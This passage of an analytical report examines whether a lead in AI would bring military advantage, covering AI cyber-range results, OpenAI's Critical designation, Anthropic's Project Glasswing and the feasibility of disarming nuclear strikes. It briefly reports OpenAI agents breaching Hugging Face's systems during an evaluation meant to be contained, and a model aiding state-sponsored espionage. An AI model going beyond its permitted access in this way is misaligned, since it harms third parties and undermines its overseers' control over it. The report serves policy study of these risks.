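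*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group of insiders, more than 100 national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy institute, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. Respondents leaned towards caution over speed and would not give priority to general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. They named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and agreed that the government lacks the capacity to test AI systems independently.

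The survey measures practitioners' beliefs about AI rather than its actual capabilities. A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who agrees to take part, although the survey's foreword cites the number of respondents as protection against bias. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

These sources are also not fully independent. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, co-wrote the survey's foreword and was one of OpenAI's interviewees. OpenAI also interviewed Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Danzig sits on RAND's board. Their agreement that adoption is the bottleneck therefore partly reflects the views of a single circle of American experts.

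### Does the 1991 Gulf War carry over?

Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do is the American-led coalition's lopsided victory over Iraq. But the coalition had other advantages. It spent about five months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia without being attacked by Iraq, then bombed Iraq for 38 days before the main ground assault. Much of the fighting took place in open desert, where Iraqi vehicles had little cover.

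Skill mattered too. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that superior technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions and a lack of warning posts. He noted that US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few losses, which would be hard to explain if the newest equipment had decided the outcome. If he is right, an AI lead would help much more against a badly trained army than a competent one. AI might even narrow the gap in skill, if a weaker army could get good staff work from a model only a few months behind the best.

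The coalition's lead was also in weapons its forces already had and knew how to use. The F-117 stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad had first flown in 1981. Aschenbrenner's one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence would have a comparable effect only if AI also shortened the testing, manufacturing and training that took up much of the time before 1991. He expects it to, which would make *T*₁ very short and could turn a lead in models into a lead in weapons, but the analogy is not evidence that this will happen.

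The Iran war is a useful comparison because the United States again had far superior forces, although the war can't be used to isolate the effect of AI. Scharre (2026) writes in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future") that the United States controlled the skies but failed to achieve its aims. Over 39 days Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and it still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote. In 1991 the coalition wanted to drive an army out of Kuwait, which its tanks and aircraft could do directly. Keeping a strait open requires stopping an opponent from repeatedly launching cheap weapons, which the United States did not manage to do despite its large technological lead.

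## Cyber attack and defence when one side has the better models

A cyber attack needs no factory or runway, so the side with the better model can use it against an enemy within days rather than years. A lead of a few months can therefore matter.

Attackers and defenders start with the same work. Both search a program for flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something the program's makers never intended, such as read private files. The attacker then uses the flaw. The defender writes a correction, called a *patch*, and has to get it onto every machine that runs the program. **A model that finds flaws helps both sides, so who gains depends on who gets it first and how fast the patches arrive.**

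### What models have done in tests

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that the model tries to take over. In one range, The Last Ones, an attack on a company takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial equipment. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in.

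| AISI's report | Model | Range | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (16 steps on average) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
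| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Mythos Preview did better in May than in April because AISI had received a newer version of the same model. A rival who watched only for new releases would have missed this improvement.

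Attacks are also getting cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of solving Zero Energy as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours. In February, Pruet and colleagues had asked how far AI would lower the resources needed for cyber threats, listing it as an open question. These prices partly answer it, though only for a simulated network.

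AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for an open-weight model. At the faster rate, that lag means the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

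Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Only six of AISI's test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests were too short to show where it would fail.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. Under the framework, a model counts as Critical in cyber if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September,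 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. It was the first model the company had placed at that level, about seven months after it first treated a model as High, the level below.

OpenAI reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The security company Irregular gave a more restrained account of a separate evaluation it worked on with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two accounts are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. Still, results from one browser and one operating system are limited public evidence for a claim about "many"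 critical systems.

The version of Astra that OpenAI planned to sell refuses most requests for help with attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up those refusals. OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and planned to give more defenders access later.

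### What a range without defenders cannot show

AISI ran Zero Energy with automated protection on the machines, but nobody watched the network or responded to alarms. It also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The range had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate.

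The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test revealed. That is a fair description of technical skill, but success against a live security team could be lower, since the team might notice a strange login in the second hour of a fifteen-hour attack and disconnect the machine. In Irregular's tests, evasion, the skill that matters most against such a team, barely improved, from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 percent for Astra, while scores for the other skills rose sharply.

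Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar distinction. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks unaided.

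In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be contained. The breach shows that models can get into a working company's network, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

### When more searching helps the attacker, and when it stops

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model attacks that exploit software flaws. In their model, when attacker and defender both invest more, the increase favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

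Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*). If the defender patches only a fraction *f* of what it finds, the attacker can use an average of 100*p*(1 − *fp*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender patches all it finds | Usable flaws if it patches a fifth |
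|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 74 |
| 99% | 1 | 79 |

If the defender patches every flaw it finds, better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. **If the defender patches less than half of what it finds, every improvement in the tools that both sides use helps the attacker.** Even a defender that patches everything it finds has to find nearly all the flaws, because an attacker may need only one. When both sides find 99 percent, the attacker still has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one flaw it can use.

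Which side gets the better model first matters just as much. If the defender has the better model and finds 90 of 100 flaws while the attacker finds 50, the attacker has about 5 usable flaws, assuming the defender patches every flaw it finds. If the attacker has the better model and the detection rates are reversed, the attacker has about 45.

Real searches aren't independent, since two sides using similar models will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps a defender who searches and patches first, because the patches remove the flaws the attacker was most likely to find. The example also has a fixed number of flaws, whereas companies add new ones whenever they write new code.

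### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The partners included the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

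The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had found there and rated serious, and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious.

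Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many of the reports were recent, so the share was bound to rise, but later figures were not much better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, had reported only about a tenth of them, and listed 202 as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

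Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, still considers AI very useful for finding them. The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its account, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's ranges don't settle that dispute, because they test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold details of a flaw until users have installed the patch, but until then outsiders have to take much of the programme's success on trust.

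Patching seems to be fast when a company repairs its own code, as Mozilla did, and slow when it depends on volunteers. In the example's terms, *f* may be close to 1 for a large browser and well below half for a neglected library that thousands of other programs use.

The head start may also be short. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched it within a month. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that as many defenders as possible should get such tools, even if some attackers get them too. His argument holds only where defenders can also patch, because giving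 the tools to a volunteer already overwhelmed by reports mostly produces more reports.

A government that wants both to attack and to defend must also decide whether to report each software flaw its better models find or keep it for its own hackers. Reporting a flaw in a common program can make everyone safer, but the patch also protects the rival's computers, so the government's hackers may not be able to exploit that flaw for long.

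### Could one strike disable retaliation?

If the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described were possible, a lead in models might become decisive at least in cyberspace.

Such a strike has to disable all of a rival's means of retaliation at once. Suppose the rival could retaliate from any of 20 separate networks, and the attack disables each with 95 percent reliability. If the failures are independent, the attacker disables all 20 only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability, this rises to 82 percent, but the rival can still retaliate nearly one time in five. AISI's 23 successes in 23 completed runs don't show that models have reached that level of reliability, because every run was on the same network.

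Networks with no internet connection are difficult to attack, because someone has to carry the attack in or corrupt a supplier. But the Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached isolated Iranian nuclear equipment and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

An attacker who breaks in early and waits can also lose a foothold whenever the victim installs a patch, changes a password or replaces a machine. If each foothold has a 5 percent chance of disappearing in a month, the chance that all 20 last the month is again 36 percent. A model that could break in from scratch within hours would reduce this problem, but it would have to do so on every network at nearly the same time without setting off an alarm.

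The effects of a cyber attack are also hard to predict. When Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it knocked out tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including some that monitored German wind turbines, but Ukrainian forces kept communicating by other means. A state can prepare for such an attack by keeping offline copies of its attack tools and renting servers abroad. Its hackers would also survive, and they need little more than laptops and a connection.

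Mitre's scenario is most plausible if all the targets share a single weakness, because their failures would then no longer be independent. Encryption is the obvious candidate. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency has called discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. Even then, the victim would still be able to use its missiles and aircraft unless the attack also disabled their command systems, which is a much harder task for nuclear forces. A strike that gains the attacker a few hours or days before a military attack therefore seems more plausible than one that removes the victim's ability to retaliate, and the attacker could not be sure in advance of gaining even that time.

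### What a state and a small group gain from the same model

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each operation. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that the report gave them little technical evidence to verify.

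Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this campaign as the point when AI went from assisting hackers to being the operator. The firm sells cyber services to the US government and recommends that Washington build up its offensive AI, so it has an interest in a dramatic reading. But the division of labour matters even if the exact percentages are wrong. China already had skilled hackers, and the model let them attack more targets with fewer people. A small group with few skilled hackers would instead gain expertise it had never had.

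The model doesn't give a state or a criminal group the other resources needed to carry out an intrusion and benefit from it. A state can use stolen plans because it has analysts to read them and weapons laboratories to apply them. It can recruit someone inside an isolated facility, and its hackers seldom have to fear arrest while they stay at home. A criminal group has few of these advantages and can do little with a stolen missile design except try to sell it.

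But a group can choose weakly defended victims. Suppose each attempt costs $168, as on Zero Energy, and succeeds against one real network in twenty. The group then pays about $3,400 for each success, which a ransom could repay many times over. A state that needs to enter one particular ministry has a 5 percent chance with the same model, and repeated attempts may only alert the ministry. A lead over rival states is therefore worth most against well-protected targets, while a small group can profit from a model that is months behind the best.

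There are many weak targets. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC found 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails and misused accounts. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be because victims and investigators are looking harder for signs of AI. But the British prime minister described a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, and CBS News reported that some of the department's services were still offline a week later.

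## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A cyber attack that delays a rival's nuclear launch by an hour helps little unless the attacker can destroy the weapons within that hour. Fearon expects such disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to strike the weapons or overthrow the government. A *counterforce strike* is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than on its cities. A state has *nuclear primacy* if it could carry out such a strike without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

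### What a surviving arsenal does to a lead

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Russia as an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The US economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the US has little leverage on issues where Russia would risk escalation.

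In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins. But even intact deterrence has limits. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low. If the United States lost the AI race, its arsenal would probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

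### Six requirements for a disarming strike

In June 2026, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, argued that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that the attacker must do at the same time:

1. Prevent *launch on warning*, in which the rival fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land.
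2. Find and destroy the rival's missile submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles.
4. Destroy its missile silos.
5. Intercept whatever missiles survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept these capabilities out of reach. He expects AI-assisted research and development to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. Aschenbrenner's argument for nuclear dominance depends on superintelligence, which he thinks could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Pimpale's case is easier to test because it relies mostly on known technologies, such as radar satellites and interceptors. His longer, earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes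 AI that can do most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent.

A disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Bombers are then at their airfields, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker only has to search for the few submarines at sea. A crisis gives the attacker more reason to risk a strike, but it also makes one harder, because the launchers scatter and more submarines leave port.

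### The odds of destroying everything

If the outcomes are independent, an attacker that destroys each target with probability *p* destroys all *n* with probability *p*^*n*. The same calculation applies to a cyber attack on 20 separate networks.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 submarines | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
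| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack is a terrible risk even if only half a submarine would survive it on average. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of a rival's ten submarines and 100 launchers, the attacker would need to be about 99.9 percent reliable against each one.

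Real outcomes would be correlated, because the attacker would use the same sensors and software to look for every submarine. Suppose there are ten submarines and a 90 percent chance that the attacker's method works, which gives it a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. There is a 10 percent chance that the rival has learned to fool the method, which lowers the chance of destroying each submarine to 50 percent. The attacker then destroys any given submarine about 94 percent of the time. If the outcomes were independent, it would destroy all ten only 54 percent of the time. Because they are correlated, it destroys all ten about 81 percent of the time, but when the method fails, about five submarines survive on average.

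**If attacks on different weapons tend to succeed or fail together, complete success becomes more likely, but failure becomes much worse.** The attacker then needs to know whether its method works against a rival that has spent years trying to defeat it, which matters more than how reliable each of the attacker's own weapons is. The chance of destroying everything can't be higher than the chance of destroying the hardest single target. A rival can reduce the danger of a shared weakness by keeping several kinds of weapon, since a radar that finds missile trucks may be useless against submarines.

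Missile defence would let the attacker miss a few targets. If the attacker could stop everything that one submarine fired, it would need to destroy only nine of the ten submarines. At 95 percent reliability, its chance of success would rise from 60 to 91 percent. Against the 100 launchers, at 99 percent reliability, being able to stop three missiles would raise the chance from 37 to 98 percent. This is why Pimpale thinks the scheme depends on missile defence.

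### Submarines

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. They were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed underwater microphones. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Pimpale thinks the United States has since lost this ability. In 2018 a retired senior naval intelligence officer said the Navy could not count on finding even China's submarines at the start of a crisis, and those were noisier than Russia's at the time.

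Pimpale suggests that combining several methods could restore the ability to track submarines. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, even a stationary one, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would see it only from time to time. He concedes that none of these methods is decisive alone, and that several have hard physical limits.

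An attacker would need to track a submarine continuously to destroy it reliably. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. Half an hour after it was last located, a submarine moving at five knots could be almost three miles away, outside that range. After four hours it could be anywhere within 23 miles, and the attacker would need more than 100 of these depth charges to cover the whole area.

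Winter-Levy doubts that AI can overcome the basic difficulty of finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't easily communicate in secret over long distances. A state can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, which is much cheaper than building a detection network that has to tell them from a real submarine. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

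Pruet and colleagues describe a future in which that estimate would be badly wrong. In their scenario, by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century at today's pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The Navy would be deploying a submarine designed for much slower progress in sensing. OpenAI's paper presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast, but the mismatch is real because a navy can't redesign a submarine fleet in a few years.

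However, faster research would not increase detection range proportionally. The paper discusses the possibility that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to deploy. But the magnetic disturbance from a hull weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would find the same submarine only about ten times farther away, even without background noise. A century of progress might still be enough, but it would have to include new methods as well as improvements to existing ones.

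### Mobile launchers

Missile-carrying trucks are easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a network for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Winter-Levy explains that AI analysis of data from such satellites could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bombard, which matters because the attacker has a limited number of warheads.

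The countermeasures are also cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside him, suggests covering roads with netting and building decoy launchers. Pimpale agrees that a state could do much of this within months, but says the attacker might adapt. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar but not cameras, so the state might add opaque fabric, turning the road into a tunnel. The attacker might then build satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gases escaping from the tunnel, and the state could respond by sealing and ventilating it or making the trucks electric. Together, these measures would turn a cheap force that could use any road into an expensive network of fixed shelters.

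Pimpale counts this as a partial success for the attacker because of the cost. But the launchers might still survive, which matters more for deterrence than the cost. Decoy trucks could also use the tunnels, and exhaust would not reveal which trucks carried missiles.

### Silos, warning time and the taboo

An attacker already knows where the silos are, but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that better accuracy makes such attacks more feasible. According to Pimpale, their 2006 study of a US strike on Russia had 2,890 warheads available for 799 aim points. It relied on several optimistic assumptions. In 2017 they noted that many countries have shorter-range missiles with a typical error of about 50 metres. With that accuracy, a five-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo.

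The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's yield, so halving a missile's targeting error lets the attacker use a warhead about one eighth as powerful. Pimpale thinks a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough if the error were 10 to 15 metres. He expects AI to help reach that accuracy, because much of the remaining work is in signal processing and guidance software.

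Smaller warheads could weaken the taboo against nuclear use because they would kill fewer people. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on US silos with half-megaton warheads would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million people through fallout. Pimpale thinks a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. But small warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where the target is. Most public models assume that an attacker would bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, which would bring back much of the fallout. Even if the strike killed few people, a submarine it missed could still retaliate against the attacker's cities.

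Winter-Levy points out that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and chose not to attack. Its leaders did not want another war and doubted that the public would accept a first strike. The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear, so restraint can come from something other than deterrence, but one case is weak evidence of what other leaders would do.

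The attacker must also hit the silos before the rival launches the missiles in them. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. Lieber and Press thought that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and decide how to respond. Pimpale therefore considers defeating launch on warning the most achievable of the requirements, and the one that depends least on AI. But the attacker would need months to position its submarines and coordinate its other forces, and if the plan leaked, the rival could move its launchers out of their garrisons.

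### What missile defence would cost

The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is much cheaper than stopping them. He then supposes that AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, which makes stopping missiles much cheaper than adding them.

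That is a hundredfold fall, whereas he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. **On Pimpale's own forecast, the interceptor only reaches parity with the missile in his example.**

One interceptor per warhead is enough only if every interceptor hits. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, each with an estimated 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, but the 44 interceptors then cover only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 percent. Decoys put the defence at a further disadvantage because they cost very little and it may waste interceptors on them.

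The forecast tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much they spend on work that AI might automate. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

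Pimpale replies that production costs include a lot of engineering by suppliers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is strong for specialised electronics made in small numbers but weaker for concrete and propellant. In his longer essay, Pimpale expects the cost of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, while AI does little to reduce the cost of the $21 million silo that holds it. Their combined cost would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests keeping several interceptors in one battery to share the cost.

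Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before the warheads separate. But most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes about 10,000 of them. Stopping ten missiles fired together from the same place would take 100,000. He estimates that this constellation would cost around $20 billion, half for interceptors at $100,000 each and half for launching them at $100 per kilogram.

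The $20 billion figure depends on assumed falls in the prices of both interceptors and launches. Pimpale estimates that the interceptors of a similar 1980s plan would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.5 million each in today's money, and launches now cost about $1,600 per kilogram. At those prices, the constellation would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion. Launch alone would account for $160 billion, so more than half of the saving would come from cheaper rockets. The $20 billion also leaves out sensors and replacing interceptors as they wear out. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two figures are compatible because they cover different systems, but they show how uncertain the price is.

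Salvos are an even bigger problem. Each extra missile the rival fired from the same place would require another 10,000 interceptors, which would cost the leader $2 billion even at Pimpale's low prices. This somewhat overstates the cost, because a submarine fires about one missile a minute and new interceptors would come into range between launches. Still, submarines are both the launchers an attacker is most likely to miss and the ones that can fire many missiles from one place.

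The calculation also holds the rival's costs fixed. Recent estimates put China four to eight months behind the United States in AI models, while Pimpale thinks an effective missile defence would take three to five years to build. Unless the gap widened greatly, the rival would have AI as good as the leader's original model long before the leader finished building its defence. The rival could then use that AI to make missiles and decoys cheaper too.

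### An attack nobody can rehearse

Fearon considers a reliable disarming strike unlikely even with superintelligence. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and a huge amount of hardware working as intended, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An AI could run millions of simulations, but each would rest on assumptions about the rival's secret forces, including how their crews would react. More computing would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't show whether the assumptions were right.

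Like the RAND study of future warfare, Fearon points to the computational difficulty of combining sensor data, though Winter-Levy is not sure this would stop extremely advanced AI. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and would be risking the country's cities if it had not.

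A successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia has a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership is dead, while Pimpale says it passes the decision to officers in a bunker. In either case, killing the leaders would be a poor way to prevent a launch, and it would also leave nobody to surrender.

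A rival that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia appears to have developed partly because it feared American missile defences. Missile submarines might also operate in large inland lakes, where enemy navies cannot follow them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm the attacker too. No missile defence could prevent this, but the state might struggle to convince anyone that it would carry out the threat.

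These objections apply most strongly to an attacker that needs to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Supporters of *damage limitation* argue that losing two cities instead of twenty is an important gain for the attacker. This approach has long been US government policy. Its critics, who include most academic specialists, reply that a strike that left 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons intact would still end in catastrophe. AI could make a partial strike more effective without settling this dispute, because how much damage a country can accept is a political judgement.

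### When a lead could outrun the response

The case for nuclear primacy is stronger if AI advances faster than the rival can respond. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, especially if AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. A window lasts until the rival has noticed the new capability and countered it. If the rival takes three months to notice a new system that tracks its mobile launchers, and another six to cover the roads they use, the launchers are exposed for nine months. If the leader had visibly spent three years building the system, the rival could have covered the roads before it was ready.

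Orbital interceptors and networks of ocean sensors would be hard to hide, but better software for analysing data that a state already collects could be almost invisible. The most worrying period might therefore follow an improvement in intelligence analysis. That improvement would still have to reveal the rival's missile submarines as well as its truck-mounted missiles, and the leading state would need enough weapons in position to strike them.

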